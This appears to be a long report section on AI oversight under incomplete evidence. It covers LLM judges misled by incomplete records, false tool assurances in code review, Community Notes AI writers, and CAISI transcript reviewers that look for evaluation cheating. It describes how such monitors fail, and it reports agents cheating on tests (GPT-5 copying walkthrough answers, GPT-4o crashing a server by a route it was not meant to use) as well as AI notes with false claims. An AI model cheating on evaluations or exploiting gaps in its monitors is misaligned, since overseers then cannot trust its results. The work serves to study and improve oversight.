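When an AI overseer finds no evidence to cite, silence is the right response only if no harm occurred. Searches fail fairly often, as Pavlíček and colleagues found when their system had to search full web archives, but a team can fix this without changing the citation rule. No search will find evidence of a harm that nobody recorded. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) makes the general point that a claim can be true or false even when the available evidence cannot settle it.

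Experimenters can simulate a failed search by hiding a document, and an unrecorded harm by deleting its entry. A harm that fits no existing category is much harder to simulate, because experimenters need a category for it before they can score it.

### A record with half its links removed

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reports the most informative test of what overseers do with an incomplete record. The test used technical standards that the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents called RFCs. When a new RFC replaces an old one, the publisher's index lists the replacement. An answer that cites a replaced document is wrong even if it quotes the document accurately.

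The experimenters used 48 cases in which a new document had replaced an old one. For each case, a program wrote a question asking which document specified a given technology on a given date, and an answer that cited the old document. AI judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the program had removed any sentence that stated the replacement, so the judges had to infer it. In some conditions they also saw a line from the index about the cited document. The experimenters then deleted the links for 24 of the 48 replacements, so the index line for those old documents read "in force".

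Judges also reviewed three kinds of correct answers:

- **Current document:** the answer cited the new RFC.
- **Earlier date:** the answer cited the old RFC, but the question asked about a date before its replacement existed. A judge that objects to anything old will fail here.
- **Decoy:** the answer cited an old RFC that a newer one had amended without replacing. A judge that objects whenever a newer document on the subject exists will fail here.

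A judge received credit for a catch only if it said that the cited document had been replaced. This rule mattered because three of the judges made some unrelated complaint about roughly two in five answers that cited the current document. The date control helped to show when a judge was flagging answers indiscriminately. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 replaced documents, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct as of their dates.

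With the complete index, the four main judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup program would have caught all of them, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' own ability. The results on the 24 faults with deleted links are better evidence.

| Judge | Both texts, no index | Index line: "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Line labeled an unverified note | Warning that the index is incomplete |
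|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judges had the same two texts in every condition. Adding the "in force" line made them miss faults they had caught without it, and no judge caught any new ones. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge raised no objection at all. When the experimenters deleted a different random half of the links, every judge again caught fewer faults, with Gemini dropping from 22 to 4 and Claude from 19 to 12.

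The "no replacement recorded" condition matters most for oversight because the statement was true. An accurate report that the record contained nothing prevented most of the objections that three of the judges would otherwise have made, and about a third of Claude's.

This experiment tests reliance on a record, not a citation rule, because the judges didn't have to cite the index and could have quoted the two abstracts to support an objection. A rule that accepted only the index as evidence would have made all 24 objections impossible. But the result suggests that an incomplete record can stop an overseer from objecting even without a citation rule. A team that drops its citation rule but keeps showing the overseer the same record may therefore gain very little.

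The two random halves overlapped, so the finding is based on 36 different faults from one collection of documents. The experimenters also deleted links at random, whereas real records tend to have gaps in particular places, such as recent amendments. A replaced RFC is also fairly easy to spot, since the new one often repeats its title and abstract. When the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 faults from the texts alone, and Gemma caught 2. Faults in contracts and regulations could be even harder to catch.

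### False alarms return with the catches

Calling the index line an unverified note, or warning that the index was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. Claude had lost only eight catches, so its recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the same changes brought back false alarms on the 48 decoys.

| Judge | Both texts, no index | Index line: "in force" | Unverified note | Warning |
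|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The index was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts case by case had no reason to flag more decoys after the warning. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges probably went back to relying on the texts instead of combining the two sources. Some of these false alarms aren't clear mistakes, because a new version of the same protocol had amended the decoy, and a reader might reasonably prefer the new version.

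A warning is more useful when the record has more gaps. For Gemini, the warning raised the catch rate on deleted links by 88 percentage points and the false-alarm rate on decoys by 12.5 points. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the warning does more good than harm when unlisted replacements are more than about one-seventh as common as mere amendments. For GPT-5.5, which gained fewer catches and more false alarms, the threshold is about two-sevenths. An organization with a nearly complete index might do better without the warning.

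### Why a missing entry reassures an overseer

The judges' trust in the index was partly reasonable, since the experimenters presented it as an official lookup and at first gave no hint that it had gaps. The warnings worked, which supports this explanation. But work on code review suggests that AI models also check reassuring information less carefully than alarming information.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security flaws in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check existed, and others falsely stated that one was missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and in one model they raised it from 67% to 79%,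 apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

In its answers, that model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the experimenters asked it directly to check each statement, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check for one unless asked. An assurance gives a model a reason to look elsewhere, whereas an alarm identifies something to check. An empty search result or a line reading "no replacement recorded" seems to act as an assurance.

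People who use analysis tools can make up for such gaps with their own tests and reviews. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that when a model simply follows the tool, the whole system misses whatever the tool misses.

### False claims that nothing contradicts

In the RFC experiment, a careful reader could infer the missing fact from the two documents, but for many false claims, no contradicting document exists. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. Somebody would probably have reported this if it were true, but nobody had a reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would spare the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the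 vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

Glockner and colleagues studied how the fact-checking organizations PolitiFact and Snopes handled 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 that involved matters such as scam websites or manipulated images, and sorted the other 75 by the main method used to refute them.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
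|---|---|
| Showed that the claim's own basis did not support it | 35 |
| Found direct counter-evidence | 20 |
| Traced it to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Pointed out that no trustworthy evidence supported it | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

Only 27% of the refutations used direct counter-evidence. In 49 of the 75 cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. For example, the claim that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts was a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation contains no denial of spying, so it counts against the claim only if the reader knows the claim is based on it. A program that searches for text resembling the claim cannot establish that connection.

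The sorting required some judgment because fact-checkers often combine methods. The claims were also all prominent and in English. The general pattern is still convincing, since people have little reason to publish denials of things nobody has yet alleged.

A citation rule should therefore let an overseer challenge the basis of a claim without proving the opposite, as Celotex did by pointing to the gap in its opponent's evidence. Overseers have an advantage over journalists in doing this, because a log often shows where a claim came from. But an overseer can't raise this kind of objection if the agent working on the benefits form makes no claim about applicants without a fixed address.

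### Evidence that arrives after the claim

Tests of fact-checking systems can hide this problem by including evidence that did not exist when somebody made the claim. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets. None of those with real-world misinformation had evidence that was both sufficient and free of material published after fact-checkers had checked the claims. In the largest dataset, about 70% of 16,244 misinformation claims came with text from a fact-checking article or a page repeating its verdict. A model trained on the PolitiFact claims scored 59% on claims with such evidence and 26% on the others.

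*AVeriTeC* (2023) introduced a dataset meant to fix these faults. It contains real claims, evidence that annotators were supposed to take only from sources published before the claim, and a "not enough evidence" label for claims they could not settle. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), only 7% of the claims in the development set carry that label. This probably understates how often evidence is missing in ordinary work, because the claims come from cases where fact-checkers had found enough to write an article. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), which covers a later dataset of claims with images, acknowledges the same selection bias and says that the dataset's labels depend on what annotators retrieved. Systems also handle missing evidence badly. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the second AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1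 on claims labeled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

Some evidence newer than the claims got into AVeriTeC anyway. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to date each piece of evidence. Of the pieces with a reliable date, 19% were newer than the claim. A model was right 84.4% of the time when given all the evidence and 78.2% when given only evidence that demonstrably predated the claim. About half of this difference came from hindsight and the rest from having less evidence. The difference was hardly present on a second dataset, which contained little evidence newer than the claims.

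For more than half of the AVeriTeC claims, Lu and Setiawan could not confirm that any of the evidence predated the claim. Many web pages are undated, so earlier evidence may have existed for some of these claims. Still, overseers usually review new work, before anyone has written the article that would settle the matter. Benchmarks that include later evidence therefore make finding a citation look easier than it will be in practice.

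### Why records favor harms that people have already noticed

A broader argument against citation rules applies even to an overseer that reads its record perfectly. Its premise is that an overseer can cite only what somebody has recorded. This is almost true by definition, although an overseer that can run code or order a trial can itself add to the record.

The next premise is that institutions decide what to measure and disclose, and that their choices leave predictable gaps in the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several examples. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers can easily spot a model's openly hostile statements about a social group, but its subtler biases are harder to measure. A good safety record can also mislead when a failure has no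 precedent, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster.

Companies may also avoid recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help the other side in court. A citation rule could strengthen the incentive not to record dangers, because a company with poor logs would face fewer objections.

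The argument also requires that unrecorded harms differ from recorded ones. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives one reason they might. She uses the term *hermeneutical injustice* for cases where a gap in a society's shared concepts prevents people from understanding or explaining an important part of their own experience. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept touching her against her will. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened, so she gave "personal" reasons, and officials turned her down. She later met other women with similar experiences, and they chose the name "sexual harassment".

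Fricker argues that such gaps mostly affect people with little influence in professions that shape shared concepts, such as law, journalism and politics. Wood's case also shows that a record can exist but omit the harm. An overseer reviewing the benefits office's decision would have found a document listing personal reasons for her departure, and could have cited it as evidence that the decision was correct.

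If these premises hold, a citation rule does favor harms that institutions have already noticed, but an overseer without the rule would not necessarily find the others. Language models learn their concepts from what people have written, so a model trained on texts from before 1975 would also have lacked the term that Wood needed. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) makes a similar point, that AI evaluators cannot apply a criterion missing from their scoring guide. The argument is therefore strongest for unrecorded harms of a familiar kind. An overseer can guess from the wording of a form that some people will struggle with it, but it may be unable to think of a harm that nobody has described. No published experiment appears to have tested either case.

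### Acting before the evidence is in

Policymakers face the same choice as designers of overseers. Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" include a proposal that rules committing governments to a definite course should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard neglects poorly measured risks and that waiting can make the missing evidence harder to obtain. They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more proof.

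They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with AI. But they consider the same lack of understanding a reason to adopt rules that make developers keep records, assess risks and report incidents, because those rules produce evidence. By the same reasoning, an uncited objection may be too weak to justify rejecting the benefits form but strong enough to justify counting how many applicants abandon it.

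In response to the complaint that their proposals would burden developers, Casper and colleagues say that documentation costs far less than product restrictions and that the leading companies have already promised to do much of it. This is plausible for a few large companies, but less convincing for an overseer that reviews thousands of changes a day and could ask for a new measurement each time.

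### What uncited alarms cost

Defenders of a citation rule can reply that uncited alarms use up attention. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* notes that developers who receive too many false warnings start ignoring them. AI agents tend to act on them instead. In one test the paper describes, an analysis tool flagged a network setting that the program needed, and the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave priority to the task. An agent that obeys a vague, uncited objection could do similar damage.

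Somebody could also use uncited warnings to obstruct work. The US Office of Strategic Services' 1944 *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* advised saboteurs to bring up irrelevant issues in meetings and urge caution. An overseer that favored a competing system could do the same. A suspicion about people nobody has studied is harder to disprove than an invented citation, which a reader can look up.

This argument supports a sufficiency rule, under which an uncited objection cannot block work by itself, more strongly than it supports an admissibility rule, which would delete the objection.

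### A separate channel for uncited concerns

One compromise is to let an overseer file a few uncited concerns that do not stop the work. No published experiment appears to have tested this on AI overseers. The closest evidence comes from an extra trial that Shah and colleagues added after seeing their main results. They let judges report a conflict between the index and the documents without saying that a document had been replaced.

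Gemini used this option for 14 of the 24 faults with deleted links. Gemma used it for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none, so it evidently did little for them. The judges almost never used it on correct answers, so it created few false alarms. But Gemini had caught 23 of these faults from the texts alone, so the option restored only some of the detections it lost with the index.

Limiting the number of concerns would make the overseer choose the most serious ones and make obstruction harder. The team could then investigate a random sample, since checking only the most plausible concerns would not show how often the overseer is right in general. If a trial confirmed that applicants without a fixed address give up, the team could add the result to the record for overseers to cite.

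### Citing a search that found nothing

An overseer could also cite its own search. For the benefits form, it might report that it searched 1,200 support emails from March to May for "address", "homeless" and "shelter" and found no complaints, but that people who abandon the form seldom write in. Readers could then repeat the search, and they would know not to take the lack of complaints as evidence that the form works.

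*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models interpret this kind of information. In one example, a user asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If a complete list of titles doesn't contain the phrase, the answer is no. If the list contains only the top 20 search results, or only the papers from the main track, the answer is unknown. The researchers created 2,500 pairs with identical questions and listed facts that differed only in coverage.

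With no special instructions, the three models wrongly answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only when the text stated whether its list was complete or partial. The models then answered both versions correctly in at least 95% of pairs. When they had to infer completeness from the type of source, they got both versions right in only 6% to 15% of pairs, usually because they treated a partial list as complete. The models showed the same weakness with real conference proceedings.

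A search report should therefore include a plain statement of what the search left out. The models in this test were fairly small, and stronger ones may need less help, but the statement takes little effort to write and is also useful to human readers. To write it, the overseer must be able to identify what its record covers. When Min and colleagues had the models describe the coverage before answering, errors most often began in that description.

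### A "cannot tell" verdict

An overseer that can only object or approve has to treat missing evidence as grounds for one or the other. A third verdict, like "not enough information" in fact-checking, avoids this. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) defines such a verdict in a firm rule with three worked examples because, without the rule, a judge tends to call a claim false when the evidence never mentions it.

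Instructions to abstain can also make a model abstain too often. When Min and colleagues told one model to answer "unknown" by default, its unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, but its unnecessary "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%. Training might work better than instructions. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a method that shows a model the same claim with and without its supporting evidence, and penalizes the model for keeping its verdict when the evidence is removed.

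Overseers also need to be able to answer "cannot tell" when their instructions leave a question open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that AI judges pick a winner even when the scoring guide does not say how to trade one criterion against another, such as safety against brevity, and that their verdicts do not show that they chose the trade-off themselves. A "cannot tell" verdict would make such cases visible. It is most useful if the overseer also says what is missing, as with the sworn statements under Rule 56.

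### When a warning works

Of these remedies, a warning that the record is incomplete has been tested most directly on AI judges. It worked for three of the four judges in the RFC experiment, but similar instructions have failed elsewhere. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed judges a low score that an earlier reviewer had supposedly given the same text. Seven of eight judges then gave lower scores. Telling a judge to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the overall effect in the case they tested.

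Liu and Gao got a similarly disappointing result. Telling a model to treat the tool's assurances as claims to verify raised its detection of flaws under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but the improvement on new code was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Adding a separate checking step worked better. One call to the model checked each note against the code and flagged the contradicted notes for the call that did the review. On new code, this raised detection from 54% to 66% for one model and by six points for a second, though the second gain might also be due to chance.

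Shah and colleagues suggest that their warning may have worked because it described a specific, real defect and the judges had the contradicting documents in front of them. No such documents exist for an unrecorded harm. If the overseer is warned that nobody counts unfinished forms, it still has no figure for how many applicants gave up, so the person who decides whether to release the form must also receive the warning.

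## Citation rules in working systems

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest working system that requires AI models to cite sources for their objections. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and AI systems have also written notes since September 2025. Most notes object to a person's post rather than to another AI system's work, but the AI writer still does an overseer's job because it has to decide whether something is wrong and find a source that shows it.

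### How an AI writer gets in

According to X's guide for developers, a note can have at most 280 characters and must include a link to a source. This is an admissibility rule, since X does not accept a note without a link. The writer also states whether the source is trustworthy, but that is only the writer's opinion.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the admission process. They work for the operator, SpaceXAI, and most of their figures cover June 2026. A new AI writer has to pass three tests on its 50 most recent notes before volunteers see any of its work:

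- **Links:** at least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- **Abuse:** at least 98% must pass a program that looks for harassment and abuse.
- **Opinion:** a model predicts whether people will find each note helpful, judging by whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinions. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that volunteers found helpful, and at most 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

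The link test checks only that a page exists, not that it supports the note. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes, 13 never submitted 50 notes, five failed the opinion test, and 15 passed everything but published nothing. So the link test ultimately excluded no accounts, although some developers may have fixed their links to pass it.

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, checks its sources more thoroughly than X requires of other writers. Before it submits a note on a post with pictures or video, another model tests whether the sources support the note by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If the note says that a video is old, the cited page must contain the same video.

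### How volunteers decide which notes appear

Only people can rate notes. They mark each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A program then looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

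rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is how generous raters are in general, and i(u) is how generous this rater is. The term f(u) is the rater's viewpoint, which the program infers from past ratings, and f(n) is how strongly the note appeals to one side. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note if the score is high enough.

Suppose that 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1, and ignore the first two terms. If all 100 find a note helpful, its score is 1. If only the 90 do, then i(n) + f(n) = 1 and i(n) − f(n) = 0, so the score is 0.5, even though the average rating is 0.9. The program also pulls every score toward zero, so a note with few ratings can't score high enough to appear. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings.

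Ratings also determine how much an AI writer may publish. Its *hit rate* is the share of its recent notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human notes fall well short of both thresholds. Among those that attracted enough ratings to count, 10.4% ended up as helpful and 9.0% as unhelpful, a hit rate of 1.4%.

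An AI writer loses quota when people dislike its notes but not when it ignores a misleading post. It therefore has an incentive to write only when it expects approval, which favors precision over recall. That may be reasonable when volunteers have limited time, but an overseer with the same incentive would not report serious harms it was unsure of.

### When the writer finds no source

The Community Writer can decline to write a note if it decides that a post needs no correction or that it cannot find enough sources. In June 2026, after an initial filter, it considered 116,599 posts from the largest list that X offers to AI writers and drafted notes for 66% of them. Other models rejected most of the drafts, so it submitted notes on only 8,981 posts. Of those posts, 946 received a note that raters found helpful.

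Miller and colleagues do not report how often a lack of sources was the reason for declining. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, give that figure for an AI writer they built and ran on X. It declined 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. The second group was about one in ten of the posts left after excluding the first.

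This is a rare measurement of how often an AI system in real use writes nothing because it lacks evidence, but nobody checked how many of those posts were false. Some may have been true, and a better search might have found sources for others. X's users could not tell these posts from the ones the writer considered harmless, because neither kind received a note.

Even when someone writes a note, X usually does not display it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. A post without a visible note may therefore have drawn several sourced objections that too few people rated or agreed on.

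### Who writes the notes that people see

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful, while using 22% of the ratings. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, calculated that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each successful note, compared with 908 for human writers. The Community Writer needs fewer ratings partly because a program deletes notes likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

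Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes. Miller and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That is plausible, but some of these posts may not have interested any human writer.

The 30% partly reflects which posts AI writers can write about. They choose from lists of posts that users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot whether a claim is true, while people can write about any post. Even the largest list covered only 73% of the posts on which human writers had produced a helpful note. An AI overseer that reviewed only work somebody had complained about would have the same limitation. It would never see the benefits form if the applicants who gave up did not complain.

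Miller and colleagues also sorted posts into ten topics and found that AI writers contributed across them. Human writers often did well on topics that were changing quickly or required a feel for nuance. Li, De and colleagues had expected this, and they also expected humans to do well on niche subjects where a volunteer has special knowledge. In all these cases, the decisive facts may not yet be on any page that an AI writer could find and cite.

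### AI notes against human notes

Li and Bakker ran their AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

A simple comparison would have been unfair because people could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while X at that time released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the scoring program keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low. The median number of ratings was 51 for human notes and 22 for AI notes.

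Li and Bakker dealt with this mainly by analyzing individual ratings instead of each note's final status. They also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and separately compared notes written at about the same time.

| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached "helpful" status, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Reached "not helpful" status, all notes | 1.1% | 4.1% |
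| Average share of helpful ratings, left-leaning raters | 80% | 68% |
| Average share of helpful ratings, neutral raters | 90% | 77% |
| Average share of helpful ratings, right-leaning raters | 73% | 67% |
| Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Reached "helpful" status, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Raters of every political leaning viewed the AI notes more favorably, and the notes' late start explains much of why fewer of them reached "helpful" status. But the advantage is smaller in the closest comparisons. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. Li and Bakker also compared the platform's scores for notes on the same post. With every post weighted equally, the AI note scored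 higher 46% of the time, which is not clearly different from half, though these scores do not correct for the AI notes' late start. The safest conclusion is that raters found this AI writer's notes at least about as acceptable as the volunteers' notes and were much less likely to reject them.

The AI writer did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. News articles seldom show whether a particular picture is fake, and the writer had no reverse image search or watermark detector. Such tools would give it evidence to cite, much as running code does for a software reviewer.

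Raters also complained that some notes were not needed, a problem that no citation could fix. Among ratings below fully helpful, they gave this reason in 37% of those for AI notes and 26% of those for human notes. The AI writer often took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. An overseer can make the same mistake by citing a good source to object to something that does not matter.

### Acceptance is not truth

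The scoring program receives only ratings, so it cannot check whether a note is true. X will display a false note if it convinces people on both sides, and may never display a true note that one side refuses to believe. Agreement between people who usually disagree is some evidence of accuracy, because one side is likely to object to a partisan error. It offers less protection against errors that nobody has a political reason to question.

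Li and Bakker did not check whether the notes were true, but raters could tag a note as incorrect, which gives a hint about accuracy. Among ratings below fully helpful, raters used this tag at about the same rate for AI notes (24.0%) as for human notes (22.6%), even though they considered the AI notes better sourced and less biased.

Direct checks of accuracy are encouraging but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and others that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The sample was from before AI writers joined, and vaccines are a subject with many good sources.

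AI writers can also widen the gap between whether a note is accepted and whether it is true. The Community Writer relies partly on a version of Grok that the operator trained on what people had previously found helpful. Li, De and colleagues warned that models trained this way could learn to write false notes that are persuasive and seem neutral, and that stronger models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. One remedy they suggest is to have one AI attack a note's sources while another defends them, as in the debate experiments.

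Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes several false notes by AI writers. One stated that an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, and attributed this to ABC News. Trump was serving his second term at the time. Human raters kept the note from appearing, although it had met the link requirement.

Another AI note claimed that a video of a large protest in Boston in October 2025 was from 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. The bot eventually corrected itself. An organization that lets people see an overseer's objections before anyone has checked them runs a similar risk, because an accusation can spread without its draft label.

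### No comparison without citations

Community Notes cannot show how much the citation rule itself helps, because every note must cite a source. To measure that, X would have to let a randomly chosen group of writers submit notes without links and have experts check the accuracy of the notes from both groups.

The nearest evidence is a correlation between the number of links in human notes and better ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in links was associated with a rating 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI notes, the number of links was practically unrelated to ratings. The links may not have caused the better ratings for human notes, since careful volunteers may both write better notes and add more links. Raters at least notice sources, since 58% of the favorable ratings for AI notes praised their sources, compared with 51% for human notes.

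### Quotations beside Petri's scores

In AI safety testing, a few specialists, rather than thousands of volunteers, read the objections. *Scorer*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's testing tool Petri, lists 36 default behaviors for the judge model to score, ranging from blackmail and deceiving the user to being fun to talk to. The judge returns the scores and their justification, a summary, and a list of quotations from the transcript, each with a description of why it is interesting.

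This citation rule is mild, because the quotations are listed separately beside the scores and the documentation does not describe any program that lowers a score when no quotation supports it. A judge could therefore rate a conversation as highly concerning while quoting only a harmless line. A researcher would soon notice this on opening the transcript, but not from only comparing average scores between models.

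The default behaviors include a general one for anything that deserves attention, so the judge can report problems that the other categories don't cover. Users can also define their own behaviors. According to the documentation, they should check a sample of the resulting scores by hand, because a judge may interpret a description differently from the person who wrote it. The documentation has no figures for how often the judge agrees with people.

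### The US government's transcript reviewers

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI, a US government center, searched its own test logs for cheating and asked for a citation with every accusation. Three AI models each receive the transcript, the intended solution to the task, and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and does not count. The list ends with an "other" category for unanticipated cheating. For each accusation, a model gives its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. A program combines the three scores, and CAISI's published results include only detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

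The "other" category lets reviewers report cheating that fits no existing category, but they still have to say where in the transcript it happened. They can therefore report a new trick if it left a trace in the transcript, but not a harm that happened outside it.

In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to take a server offline by exploiting a particular software flaw, but instead flooded it with random data until the server stopped responding. A reviewer could cite the transcript to prove what the model did, but had no clear rule to cite against it, because CAISI's instructions had not required the model to use that flaw. CAISI has since added such a rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that clearer task rules reduced false alarms, and that showing reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. In Hosho's experiment, a written list of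 defects also reduced false alarms.

CAISI deliberately had its reviewers flag too much at first, such as every internet search, so that it wouldn't miss whole types of behavior. It then refined the instructions to remove false alarms. The message numbers made this practical because people could go straight to the relevant place in a long log. A team could handle uncited concerns the same way, collecting them freely at first and tightening the rules once it knows which ones turn out to be right.

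### How well the reviewers agree with people

CAISI staff confirmed cases of cheating, including three in which GPT-5 found the answer to a hacking challenge in an online walkthrough. CAISI has not published how many accusations its staff rejected, and it acknowledges that the tool may have missed some cheating. Readers can therefore trust the published cases but cannot calculate the tool's precision or recall.

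In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) collect advice from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and other evaluators. They note that AI reviewers sometimes claim a transcript contains something it clearly does not, and say that requiring them to cite the relevant lines reduces such claims. This is the most direct endorsement of a citation rule by people who run AI overseers, but they give no measurement of the effect. They also say that much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments and anecdotes.

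In their own example, an AI reviewer had to decide whether agents in a cybersecurity test had refused their task. On 400 transcripts, it matched a human researcher's labels almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998. But a refusal is one of the easiest things to find and cite, because it usually appears in the agent's own words.

Results were less consistent on harder questions. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI reviewers to find four kinds of flaw, such as broken tools or answers the agent could look up, in tests of AI agents. The reviewers found real flaws in five widely used tests, including some that a person reading transcripts at random would probably have missed. They also missed some flaws, and their performance varied substantially with the test, the kind of flaw and the model. The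 people who graded the 742 transcripts in the final comparison could see the AI reviewers' output, which may have increased agreement between the two.

Mohl and colleagues chose the flaws from a published checklist of 30 criteria. They set aside eight, some because the evidence would not be in a transcript. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but the measured performance therefore covers only flaws that a reviewer could have cited.

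They also worked out how many clean transcripts it takes to trust a test. If a share v of transcripts contains a flaw and the reviewer catches a share s of those, the chance that n transcripts produce no objection is

(1 − vs)ⁿ.

If 5% of transcripts are flawed (v) and the reviewer catches 50% of the flaws (s), the chance that every review comes back clean falls below 5% after about 120 transcripts. So 120 clean reviews are good evidence that fewer than one transcript in 20 is flawed. If the reviewer catches only 5% of the flaws because most of them leave no trace, reaching the same confidence takes about 1,200 clean reviews. If the reviewer can't catch any flaws, no number of clean reviews is enough.

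### Asking human reviewers to be specific

*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025, an AI conference, in which an AI system offered human reviewers feedback on more than 20,000 peer reviews. The system looked for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks, and suggested how to fix them. For example, if a reviewer wrote only that a method was not new, useful feedback would be to ask which earlier work had already done it. Other AI models tested the feedback, and reviewers received it only if it passed every test.

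Reviewers were free to ignore the suggestions. Of those who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, together adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them more informative. Reviewers selected to receive feedback also had longer discussions with the papers' authors.

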